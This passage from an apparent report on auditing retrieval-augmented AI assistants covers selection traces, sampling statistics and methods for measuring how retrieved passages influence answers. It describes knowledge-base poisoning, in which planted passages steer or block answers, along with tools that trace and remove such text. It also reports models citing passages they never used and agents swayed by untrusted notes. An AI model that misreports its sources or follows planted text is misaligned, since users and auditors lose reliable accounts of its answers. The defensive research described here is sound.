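The auditor has to decide which date determines the policy that applies. If the customer bought the laptop in August, the old policy may still govern the purchase, and C might be the right document. The auditor also needs to know when the retailer recorded the change. If its staff marked the old policy as expired only on 5 September, even a filter that removes expired policies would have let C through on 3 September. The fault would then lie with the late update, which the auditor can see only if the record contains both the date the policy expired and the date staff marked it as expired.

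Collections of laws are harder to test, as de Martim explains in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026). A new law can override an old one without naming it. De Martim argues that a program shouldn't infer such a repeal silently and should instead rely on an official decision or refer the question to a person. Amendments often print only the changed words, so an auditor may have to combine several documents to find out what the law was on a given day. A court can also change how a provision applies without changing its text, and a check of versions would miss this. Similarity scores don't help either, because the old and new versions of a rule may use nearly the same words.

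### Finding the faulty stage in many requests

An auditor can trace one lost document by hand, but not thousands. Naveed and colleagues built RAGLog, a tool that uses a pipeline's logs to diagnose which stages were faulty, without needing the correct answers. For example, if the search found the necessary evidence but the reranker excluded it, the fault is in the reranker.

On 1,500 ordinary runs, RAGLog scored 0.73 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls both when a tool misses faults and when it raises false alarms. Two general-purpose coding agents scored 0.58 and 0.52 on the same logs. RAGLog took about five seconds and half a cent per run. Language models that had the correct answers, not people, produced the reference labels, so the score measures agreement with those models. The tool is therefore better suited to choosing which requests to examine than to deciding a dispute.

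*RAGExplorer* (2026) describes another tool, which runs a fixed sequence of checks and assigns each wrong answer a single main cause. The tool attributes an error to the model overlooking the evidence only if the context contained all of that evidence. Assigning one cause per answer makes errors easy to count but hides cases in which two stages failed.

To test the settings claim, *Configuring RAG Systems* (2026) suggests comparing a trace with one from a run known to be good and looking for the first difference. The retailer could keep a few dozen verified requests and rerun them after each update. If an update has changed how the system splits documents, the first difference would appear in the passages, well before anyone noticed a wrong answer.

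### Counting how often each source appears

A single request can't show whether the assistant favours a source. Suppose the retailer sells its own brand of laptop alongside others, and its published rule ranks product guides only by relevance. An auditor can start by measuring exposure. *Who Benefits from RAG?* (Dehghan and McDonald, 2026) defines the exposure of a group of documents as the average number of them that the model receives per query. Each document counts equally, whatever its rank, because the model processes the whole list.

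If 10,000 product questions led the assistant to show 50,000 passages, of which 20,000 came from own-brand guides, those guides have an exposure of 2 and a share of 40%. Whether that is too much depends on their share at the earlier stages:

| Stage | Own-brand share of passages |
|---|---|
| Whole collection | 20% |
| Candidates from the searches | 22% |
| After fusion | 22% |
| Shown to the model | 40% |

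In this invented example, the increase happens after fusion, so the auditor should examine the reranker and the packing. The explanation may be innocent. For instance, own-brand guides may be shorter and so fit into the token budget more easily.

Exposure can affect what users read. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) compared several ways of ranking documents and found that the balance between groups in the generated answers closely followed the balance in the retrieved documents. But more exposure for a group doesn't always bring more accurate answers about it. In Dehghan and McDonald's tests on Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the two was sometimes strongly positive and sometimes strongly negative.

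The auditor can compare matched queries to separate a preference from a difference in the questions, for example by writing 200 pairs of questions that differ only in the brand, such as how to replace the battery in an own-brand laptop and in a rival's. Suppose the right guide reaches the model for both questions in 130 pairs, for neither in 10, for only the own-brand question in 45, and for only the rival's in 15. If the system treated both brands alike, the 60 pairs where only one guide arrives should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand tries.

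The rival's guides might be more poorly written. The auditor can check this by swapping the brand names in the guides as well and running the test again. If the advantage moves with the name, the system is responding to the brand and not to the quality of the text.

A published rule may also allow some favouritism. If the retailer openly adds 0.05 to the score of every own-brand guide, the auditor should subtract 0.05 from those scores before comparing the brands. Only an advantage that remains after the subtraction would break the rule.

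### Drawing a random sample

A program can check the access rules and recompute the packing for every record in the log. A person has to do other tests, such as deciding whether an undated passage is out of date. The auditor can do these on a random sample of records.

Suppose the auditor examines 600 records and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.5%, the chance of finding none would be 0.995 to the power of 600, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.5%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of records gives approximately this upper limit. A single failure among the 600 would raise the limit to about 0.8%.

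At a million requests a day, an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate would still allow 5,000 failures daily. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 records without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the log is complete, the sample is random and the reviewer recognises every failure. If 1% of requests are missing from the log, all of them could be failures, and the limit for all requests rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%. The auditor should choose the records, and only after the retailer has published a commitment to the log, so that nobody can prepare the chosen records in advance. If the reviewer misses a fifth of the failures, the limit rises from 0.5% to about 0.6%.

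A low overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If 1% of customers write in Welsh, a sample of 600 will contain only about six of their requests. Six records without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. An auditor worried about a particular group should draw a separate sample from it.

### Tracing a wrong answer to a planted document

Some wrong answers come from poisoning, in which someone plants text in the collection. If the collection takes in supplier documents or web pages, an outsider may be able to add a passage that ranks high for a particular question and leads the model to a particular answer. An investigator works backwards from a question and wrong answer that a user has reported.

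*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a tool for tracing a reported answer to poisoned passages. It retrieves the top five passages for the question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce that answer, whether or not the answer is true. It removes the passages that are and searches again until it has five judged harmless.

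The test covered 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three datasets, with five planted passages per question. The tool classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the passages correctly and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. Asking the answering model which passages it had used was less reliable and missed up to a third of the planted passages.

RAGForensics looks for passages that support the wrong answer, not for signs of bad intent. If the laptop customer complained about being told 14 days, the tool would probably flag C, a genuine policy that is out of date. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the wrong answer remains, planted text didn't cause it. If the answer changes, somebody still has to find out who wrote the passage and why. The tool also can't trace attacks that produce random errors, because a random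 error doesn't point to any particular passage.

Largely the same team then built RAGOrigin. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) explains that examining only the passages the model received isn't enough, because an attacker may have planted others that ranked just below the cutoff. Those would move up as soon as the operator deleted the ones above them, which is another reason to log rejected candidates.

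RAGOrigin works down the ranked list of passages in groups of five. It has the model answer from each group alone and stops when half of the groups do not produce the wrong answer. It then gives each passage examined three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a second model can predict the question from it, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. The tool puts the scores on a common scale, averages them for each passage and splits the passages into two clusters. It labels the cluster with the higher average as planted.

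In tests on five datasets, with 100 wrong answers for each of nine attacks, RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of the harmless passages and missed almost none of the planted ones. RAGForensics did much worse on attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer, missing up to 87% of the planted passages. Text in those passages caused the model that judged them to make errors.

RAGOrigin always splits the passages into two clusters, so it will flag some as planted even if none were. All the wrong answers in these tests came from successful attacks, but most real complaints probably have other causes. If the retailer checks 1,000 passages and two are planted, a false alarm rate of 3% would flag about 30 harmless passages.

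A newer tool, RAGCharacter, relies more directly on a selection trace. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, log the ranked list, the exact prompt and the position of each passage in it. After a suspicious answer, the tool looks for the answer's words in the logged passages, masks them and runs the model again. If the wrong answer persists, it masks whole passages one at a time, then sentences and phrases in the most suspicious passage. The aim is to find the planted words so the operator doesn't have to delete a passage that is mostly sound.

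Across five attacks and six models, the average F1 for finding the planted characters ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one dataset and from 0.69 to 0.96 on a harder one. These scores are for words found by text matching, not by masking. They mainly show that planted passages tend to state the wrong answer outright. An attacker whose passages only implied the wrong answer would be harder to catch.

The choice of model mattered more than the type of attack. On the easier dataset, GPT-5-mini's answers matched planted text in 3% to 6% of cases, because it usually declined to answer. Answers from Gemma, a small open model, matched it in 86% to 95% of cases.

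All three tools start from a suspicious answer, so somebody or something has to notice it first. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a method that looks for planted answers without knowing the wrong answer in advance, so an operator could run it before anyone complains. In the paper's own comparison, the method detected planted answers better than RAGForensics and took less time per question.

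### When developers tuned the rule on test questions

The retailer may also publish how well its rule works, for example that the assistant answers 87% of test questions correctly. A selection trace can show that the retailer followed the rule, but not that this figure is sound. The figure is probably too high if the developers chose the rule using the same test questions, a problem that Li and Long call context overfitting.

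Their example is a developer who compares 64 recipes, each combining an instruction, a retrieval rule and a layout for the prompt. Suppose all 64 have a true error rate of 20% and the developer tests each on the same 256 questions. Some recipes will do better by luck, and the developer will pick one of those. Li and Long estimate the apparent gain as

σ × √(2 × ln M / k)

where M is the number of recipes, k is the number of test questions and σ is the standard deviation of the error on a single question, here 0.4. This gives about 0.07, so the winner could appear to have an error rate of 13%.

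Li and Long also give a correction that an auditor can add to the published error rate. At 95% confidence it is √((ln M + ln 20) / 2k), which is 0.12 in this example, so the auditor could conclude that the true error rate is at most 25%. The correction is cautious. In tests on customer questions to a bank, it was roughly three to twelve times as large as the actual gap.

The request log contains none of the information this correction needs, so the auditor has to ask the developers. Li and Long provide a checklist of six questions, which in simpler terms are:

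- Which data did the developers use to build the rule, and which data did they use to score it?
- How many instructions, retrievers and rerankers did they try, and did they fix the list before scoring?
- Did they reuse test questions, labels, criticisms or manual edits from one round to the next?
- Does the final system always take the top passages, or does it choose at random, and with what starting probabilities?
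- Which filters or shortlists narrowed the options, and how much of the starting probability did the remaining options have?
- Is there a set of test questions that no stage has used?

Developers can easily understate the number of versions they tried by counting the final 64 and forgetting months of informal experiments. Li and Long warn that a company could report a small number in this way. Reporting the full number would make little difference, because the correction grows slowly with the number of versions. It is 0.12 for 64 versions and would be 0.15 for 6,400.

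The last question on the list matters most. If the auditor writes test questions that the developers have never seen, the auditor doesn't need to correct for the number of versions, and only ordinary sampling error remains. In an extreme test, Li and Long put some or all of eight test questions into the prompt as worked examples. As the number of leaked questions rose, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the test questions reached 100%, while its accuracy on new ones fell to zero.

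### Documents that never became candidates

The customer's laptop was faulty, and in many countries the law gives buyers of faulty goods rights that last longer than a shop's return period. Suppose the retailer has a document about these rights, G, which would have been more useful to the customer than A, B or C. G isn't in the trace, either because nobody added it to the index or because the searches didn't return it.

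If G was never in the index, no search of the index will show that it is missing. The auditor needs an independent list, such as the legal department's register of policies in force, to compare with the documents in the index snapshot.

If G was in the index, the auditor can run an exhaustive search that compares the question with every passage. This finds close passages that the approximate search skipped. But if G was missed because the embedding model ranked it low, an exhaustive search with the same model will rank it low again, so the auditor should also run a deep keyword search and a search with a second embedding model.

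Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) show in *With Argus Eyes* that some omissions are systematic. They represented people, places and other subjects by the first paragraphs of their Wikipedia articles and used related subjects as queries. For each query, they ranked the right paragraph against 799 unrelated ones. With Contriever, a common embedding model, the right paragraph reached the top 50 only about 11% of the time on average, compared with 6% for random selection. Real questions would probably do better, because these queries were only loosely connected to their targets, as an architectural style is to a church.

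Taghavi and colleagues could also partly predict from a paragraph's embedding how often searches would find it. The correlation between predicted and measured rates ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, depending on the embedding model. An operator could use these predictions to identify documents that searches are likely to miss before building the index. When the researchers added explanatory text to such documents, a measure of ranking quality rose by an average of 4.5 points on a 100-point scale.

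The auditor needs human judgments to decide whether a passage is relevant, because none of these searches can do so. Random sampling is a poor way to collect those judgments for a single question. If a reviewer reads 600 random passages from a collection of 10,000 and finds nothing relevant, the collection could still contain about 50 relevant passages. A more efficient method is to have people judge the combined top 100 results from several different searches. The auditor can also start from an important document such as G, write questions that the document should answer, and see whether the assistant retrieves it. Both methods can still miss a document that every search ranks low and nobody thought to ask about.

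People also have to judge whether the rule itself is good. For the laptop request, the pipeline followed the retailer's rule exactly and still gave the model an outdated policy. The auditor can use the traces to replay a month of requests under a different rule, such as one that drops expired policies, and list every request where the selection changes. People would then have to compare the two selections without knowing which rule produced which.

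## Why the trace does not explain the answer

Suppose the retailer's assistant tells the customer, "You have 30 days to return the laptop, or 14 in some cases." The selection trace shows that the model received B, A and C, with reranker scores of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.63. The 14 days must have come from C or from the model's training, so C probably mattered more than A and B for that half of the sentence, even though it had the lowest score. The scores therefore don't measure how much each one contributed to the answer.

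The reranker computes a passage's selection score before the model runs, and the score measures how well the passage matches the question. A passage's influence is the change it causes in the output, which depends on the model and the rest of the prompt, including the other passages. A passage with the same score can therefore have a large influence on one model's answer and none on another's.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) compared passages' retrieval scores with their influence on the answer. Two retrievers ranked passages for questions from three datasets, and three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered using the top ten. The researchers estimated each passage's influence by running the models on different subsets of the ten. Retrieval scores and influence were "generally not meaningfully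 correlated". Depending on the models and the dataset, the retriever's top passage was missing from the three most influential ones for 16% to 77.5% of questions. If influence were unrelated to rank, this would happen for about 70% of questions, so the worst combinations did no better than chance. A few passages had a lot of influence and the rest had almost none.

Similarity is no better a substitute for influence in *TokenShapley* (2025), which concludes that similarity fails to find the text that matters. In its test on news articles, removing the text that OpenAI's embeddings rated most similar lowered the log-probability of the model's output by only 0.46.

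### Answers from training

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether answers came from the passages. They took a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gives the false value, it has used the passages, but if it repeats the original value, which is no longer in the prompt, it has answered from its training.

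Six open models answered from training in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases this test could decide. Within one model family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The rate also depended on how wrong the false date was. A 7-billion-parameter model answered from training in 4.6% of cases when the date was moved by two to five years, and in 16.3% when it was moved by more than a century. Less plausible passages therefore had less influence, and a relevance score doesn't normally measure plausibility.

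Training also affects how well a model reads. In *MemoReason* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to read documents slightly better when they agreed with what it already knew. It answered 95.7% of questions correctly when the documents contained real facts, 91.9% when the researchers replaced 80% of the facts with invented ones, and 92.3% when they replaced all of them.

A selection trace cannot list training as a source. According to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), language models can't currently trace their output back to the data they learned from. If the assistant correctly mentions a legal guarantee that none of the three passages covers, nothing in the trace will explain the mention.

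### Order, distraction and conflict

The reranker scored B before B had a place in the prompt, so the score can't reflect any effect of B's position. How much position matters is uncertain. Earlier research found that models favour certain positions, but when Randl and colleagues shuffled their ten passages, a passage's influence depended on its content and not its place in the order. They suspect that their prompts were too short to show the effect, since the passages averaged only 50 to 90 words. The retailer can test its own system by asking the same questions with the passages in several orders.

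Irrelevant passages can also change a model's answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment that tested six models on questions they had answered correctly without any context. When the researchers added a passage, the models no longer gave the correct answer in more than 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. Those models are old, but the result shows that a passage can do harm without containing a wrong answer, so a low selection score doesn't guarantee that a passage was harmless.

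When a single passage contradicts a model's training, the model usually follows the passage. In the same paper's tests, four of five models did so in at least 94% of cases. The answer to the laptop prompt is harder to predict because the passages also contradict each other. A and B give the current period, while C gives the old one. The model might ignore C, follow C, or mention both periods, and the passages' scores don't show which it will do.

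### Citations to passages the model did not use

A citation of A at the end of the assistant's sentence does not show that the assistant used A, because the model writes its citations too. They are no more reliable than the reasons a selecting model gives for its choices. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations, where the passage supports the claim, from faithful ones, where the model also used the passage to produce the claim. The paper studies post-rationalisation, in which a model first settles on an answer and then searches the passages for something that fits.

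In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the earlier paper's test with better controls. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a retrieved passage it hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer and cited the summary.

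The citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, but in only 2.9% on questions about other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on one dataset.

These figures show how easily matching words attract a citation, but not how many ordinary citations point to unused passages, because nobody plants words in ordinary passages. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the planted words really were in the cartoon passage, so citing it was partly justified for a model told to answer from the passages.

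Abbas and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In their four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims that came from training carried a citation, about the same share as for claims that came from the passages. They also tested software that checks whether a passage supports a claim, and it detected the claims from training no better than chance. This is partly a weakness of the software, since the researchers had removed the claimed value from every passage and a good checker should have rejected these claims. But in ordinary use even a perfect checker would accept such a claim, because the unaltered passage supports it.

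### ProvenAI's three measurements

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) presents a system that measures correctness, citation fidelity and influence separately. An answer is correct if it matches the reference answer. Citation fidelity compares the titles of the cited documents with those the benchmark lists as necessary, and it falls when the model cites a wrong document or omits a necessary one.

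A model with 3 billion parameters answered 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The model received ten passages per question and could cite two. It answered 53.5% correctly, with an average citation fidelity of 71.6%. The model therefore often cited the right articles but gave an answer that the scoring program marked as wrong. Some of these answers were probably correct but worded differently, since the program compares strings of text.

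To measure influence, ProvenAI removes one passage, has the model answer again, and calculates

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

Each change is 1 minus the share of words or citations that the two versions have in common. ProvenAI then gives every passage one of four labels:

| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
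| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

The threshold is the median for that question, subject to a minimum. The system is therefore designed to label about half of the passages as influential, whether their effects are large or small.

Faizan and Alharthi switched off the influence test for the full set because it needs 11 runs per question. Their evidence for a gap between citation and influence is a single question, which asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly said yes and cited exactly the right two documents. ProvenAI labelled one of these as used and the other as a hallucinated citation. It also labelled seven of the eight uncited passages as influential.

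The influence scores make this case less convincing. They averaged 0.97 out of a possible 1. If that average covers all ten passages, even the "hallucinated citation" must have scored at least about 0.7. Scores this high suggest that removing almost any passage made the model reword its answer. "Yes, both were American" and "They had the same nationality" give the same answer but share no words, so the formula would score them as completely different.

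The formula can also miss influence, as Faizan and Alharthi acknowledge. If removing a passage lowers the probability of the chosen word from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still writes the same word, so the score is zero. A better measure would compare the probabilities, but the software they used didn't provide them.

### Removing one passage at a time

With access to the model's probabilities, an auditor can measure influence without generating a new answer. The program gives the model the original answer after a shortened prompt and reads off the probability of each token. For A, the calculation is

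influence of A = P(answer | B, A, C) − P(answer | B, C)

Researchers call this leave-one-out. It takes k + 1 runs for k passages, so the laptop request needs four. Testing all of a million daily requests would take four million extra runs, though the retailer could test only disputed answers.

The auditor can also test where a single statement, such as "or 14 in some cases", came from. The program computes the probability of only those words, given the prompt and the preceding part of the answer. The test can miss C's influence if the answer has already mentioned 14 days, because the model can then repeat the number from its own text even without C.

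Testing smaller pieces takes more runs. The laptop prompt has 2,000 tokens, so removing each token separately would take 2,001 runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that far fewer can be enough. Its method combines derivatives, which measure how the output responds when the program slightly suppresses each token, with random probes of how the tokens interact. Estimating every token's effect with an error proportional to ε takes a number of runs proportional to √(log(1/ε)) / ε, however long the prompt is. The paper also proves that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better.

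The proof assumes that the effects of complex interactions between tokens shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues found a decline consistent with this in a model with 1 billion parameters. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies selling access to hosted models don't normally provide.

### When two passages state the same fact

Single removal fails badly when passages repeat each other, as A and B do. Suppose C stays in the prompt throughout, and the model gives "30 days" these probabilities:

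| Passages in the prompt besides C | Probability of "30 days" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| Only A, or only B | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Removing either passage A or passage B alone lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94, so each gets a score of 0.01. An auditor who looked only at these scores would conclude that neither passage mattered, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.75.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions from one benchmark of long documents. In about a fifth of them, a required fact also appeared outside the place that the benchmark listed. They then tested questions that models had answered correctly from pages with at least two copies of the fact. In 41% to 56% of cases, the model still answered correctly when they hid the listed copy but not when they hid every copy. They tested only 25 to 32 questions per model, but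 the effect was clear in all four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol.

One remedy is to remove all copies together, which requires finding them. Searching for the same number isn't precise enough, because "14 days" may be a delivery time in one passage and a return period in another. Yuan and colleagues had a model check whether each possible copy stated the same fact. Hiding the copies the model accepted achieved 78% of the additional effect of hiding every annotated copy.

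Training acts like another copy of the passage that the auditor can't remove. If a model already knows the answer, deleting the passage may change nothing even though the model read it. This probably explains why single removal did poorly when Abbas and colleagues used it to judge whether answers came from training or the passages. It scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the probabilities of the disputed words with and without any passages scored 0.79 on average, which they still consider too inaccurate to act on. They add that this comparison measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

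### Fitting a formula to random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove several pieces of text at once. The program draws random subsets of the context, runs the model on each and records the probability of the original answer. It then fits a simple formula that predicts this probability from the pieces present. For the laptop request, it would be

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w_A × a + w_B × b′ + w_C × c

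The variables a, b′ and c are 1 if passages A, B and C, respectively, are in the prompt and 0 if they aren't. The weights w are the influence scores. The left-hand side converts the probability p to an unbounded scale, because a sum of weights could otherwise give a probability above 1.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues noticed that a statement usually depends on only a few pieces of text, so their fitting method pushes most weights to zero. In one example, this let them score 98 sentences with 32 runs, while removing one sentence at a time would have needed 99.

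The formula assumes that each passage contributes the same amount whatever else is in the prompt, which isn't true of A and B. When fitted to the four combinations in the example, without pushing any weights to zero, it gives each passage a weight of about 2.2. It then predicts a probability of 0.98 with both passages, 0.85 with one and 0.40 with neither, while the true values are 0.95, 0.94 and 0.20. The weights correctly show that A and B matter, but the formula underestimates the probability with only one of them.

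When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their documents, it split the score among copies of the same passage. The passage listed in the benchmark scored about a third as high as such passages did without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. An auditor who read only the top five passages would usually have missed it.

Later methods mostly try to reduce the amount of computation. Liaw and colleagues mention some that reuse stored calculations, test large blocks before small ones, or run the removals on a smaller model, but point out that the accuracy of such shortcuts is not guaranteed. *TracLLM* (2025) adapts removal methods to long contexts but still takes hundreds of seconds per answer, according to *AttnTrace* (2025).

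### Shapley values

A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average difference a passage makes when the passages join the prompt one by one in random order. If v(S) is the probability of the answer with the set of passages S, the value for passage i among k passages is

φᵢ = Σ [s! × (k − s − 1)! / k!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and s is the number of passages in S. With only A and B, there are two equally likely orders. If A joins first, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.94. If it joins second, it raises the probability from 0.94 to 0.95. Its value is therefore

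½ × 0.74 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.375

B also gets 0.375, so the two values add up to the whole increase of 0.75. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, interchangeable passages always get equal values, and a passage that never changes anything always gets zero. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) recommends the method partly for these properties, because its goal is to divide revenue among the documents behind a summary.

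The number of runs needed to test every subset doubles with each additional passage. Three passages have 8 subsets, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Randl and colleagues therefore use at most ten subsets per passage, or 100 for ten passages, and average many estimates from them. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* reduces the number of runs by grouping documents into clusters.

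*MaxShapley* (2025) calculates Shapley values with less computation. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources depends on its best source for each point, which makes the Shapley values easy to calculate exactly. But the ratings only measure support. The program never reruns the original model without a source, so it can't show that the source changed the answer, though it may still be a fair way to pay publishers.

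| Method | Runs for 3 passages | Runs for 10 passages | Score for A in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 4 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Fitted formula (ContextCite) | Chosen by the user, often 32 or 64 | Chosen by the user, often 32 or 64 | 2.2 on the converted scale |
| Shapley value, exact | 8 | 1,024 | 0.375 |
| Shapley value, sampled by Randl and colleagues | 8 | 100 | About 0.375 |

The scores 0.01 and 0.375 are both correct, but they measure different things. The probability would have fallen by 0.01 if only A had been missing. The value of 0.375 is A's share of the credit under a rule that treats A and B equally. It doesn't mean the model relied on both to the same extent, because it might have used only A.

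### Agents and the origin of a text

A text's influence is more serious when the model acts on what it reads. An agent may take the right action and still be sensitive to a text that had no authority to decide it. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks to test this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. Each prompt mixed material such as the user's request and trusted records with outdated preferences or outside notes, and the model had to choose a tool and its settings.

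The main test added one statement to the prompt and changed only the label that marked its source as trusted or untrusted. Across five models, changing the label altered 1.7% of choices when the statement supported the right choice and 5.4% when it supported a wrong one. Relabelling a misleading statement as untrusted corrected 4.0% of choices and turned 1.2% from right to wrong. The label therefore had some effect, but untrusted statements still influenced the models' choices. An explicit instruction about which sources to trust reduced the rate of errors caused by misleading untrusted statements from 14.9% to 9.5%.

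In one task about airline baggage, the user had authorised two bags, but an outdated preference was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two. Without the authorisation it chose four, and without either it chose two again. An auditor who removed only the preference would have seen no change in the action, because the preference visibly affected it only when the authorisation was absent. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. The tasks contained misleading text by design, so none of these rates applies to ordinary use.

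Liao and colleagues also scored all 256 subsets of the eight pieces of context in each task. Combinations that included unauthorised, misleading text accounted for more than their expected share of the effects when averaged over all subsets, but not when the prompt contained nearly all the context. An engineer can therefore use a Shapley value to find a passage that would strongly influence the answer if better evidence were missing. An auditor who wants to know how the passage affected a particular request should also remove it from the full prompt.

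The retailer could run a similar test on C. It could add "replaced on 1 September" to the passage, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the assistant still mentions 14 days.

### Reading the model's internals

Some methods avoid most of the reruns by using the model's internal values. The simplest use attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. *AttnTrace* uses these weights to trace an answer to parts of the context. *Tokengeist* (2026) does the same for conversations with agents, tracing influence back through earlier turns. It needs one run, compared with 64 for ContextCite, and in its tests the attention methods found the original source more often (89.5% to 94.1% against 83.2% to 84.5% on one dataset). But a high attention weight doesn't prove that the answer would have changed without the text, so an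 auditor should confirm important results by removing the text and rerunning the model.

Activation patching goes further by changing the calculation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model twice on the same question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to add a citation.

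In one study, citation depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. This suggests that citing can run in parallel to answering, which would explain how a model can cite a passage it didn't use. Strengthening the components identified in the study restored more than 90% of missing citations in one test, so these components do affect citing. The study covers one fairly small model and mostly simple questions with one document, and larger models may work differently.

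All these methods need access to the model's weights or internal values. The retailer can use them if it runs an open model, but usually can't if it rents a hosted one.

### When it is enough to know what the model received

A company could fairly reply that most audits don't need any of this. If the retailer has promised never to use superseded documents, it broke that promise when it put C into the prompt, whether or not C changed the answer. Similarly, an insurance officer's assistant breaks access rules if it receives a file the officer isn't allowed to see, even if the model ignores it. For duties like these, the final prompt and the selection trace are enough evidence.

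A trace can also rule out C's influence through the context if it shows that neither C nor any copy or summary of it was in the prompt. Engineers can remove an outdated policy from the collection without first proving that it caused a particular mistake.

In other cases, people need to know whether an answer has support more than where it came from. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a system that splits a finished answer into single claims and searches for evidence for each. The system found support for 87.4% of 23,093 claims in a simulated investment workflow and for 69.6% of 3,082 claims in answers to general questions. An analyst who has to sign a report can use the claims and their evidence to check the figures, whether the model took them from a document or drew them from its training. However, a language model judged the support, and Saxena and colleagues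 haven't yet compared its judgments with human reviewers' judgments.

A dispute about cause requires evidence of influence. A rejected applicant may want to know whether a note about her pregnancy changed the assistant's recommendation. The trace can prove that the model received the note, which may already be a breach, but not that she would have received a better recommendation without it. The same problem arises if the retailer has to compensate customers only for losses that the outdated policy caused, or if a publisher's payment depends on how much its articles contributed to an answer.

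### What an influence score leaves unexplained

Suppose the auditor establishes that removing C lowers the probability of "or 14 in some cases" from 0.90 to 0.02. This is strong evidence that C caused the statement, but it doesn't explain how. The model may have failed to detect that the policy was out of date, or it may have detected this and included the old period anyway because the customer didn't give a purchase date. Both explanations are consistent with these probabilities.

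Yuan and colleagues point out that if two parts of the context, A and B, state the same fact, removing A, B or both won't reveal which one the model used. Liao and colleagues similarly warn that their measurements don't establish "a unique internal reasoning path". Activation patching can narrow down the possibilities, but van Dort and Heuss note that it identifies components that matter, not the connections between them.

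An influence score also applies only to the model version on which it was measured. A newer version may resolve the conflict between A and C differently, may have learned the answer in training, or may give more weight to dates. If the auditor tests the new version and finds that C has no influence, C may still have influenced the answer the customer received. The test needs the exact final prompt, the same settings and the same model version. A hosted model's name doesn't reliably identify its version.

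Without access to probabilities, the auditor has to generate many answers and count them. About ten answers from each prompt would usually be enough to tell a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.20. Telling 0.95 from 0.94 would take roughly 8,000 answers from each prompt, and the provider might update the model before the auditor finished. Since the retailer can't archive a hosted model, it has to run the removal tests while the provider still offers the version that answered the customer, and store the results with the trace.
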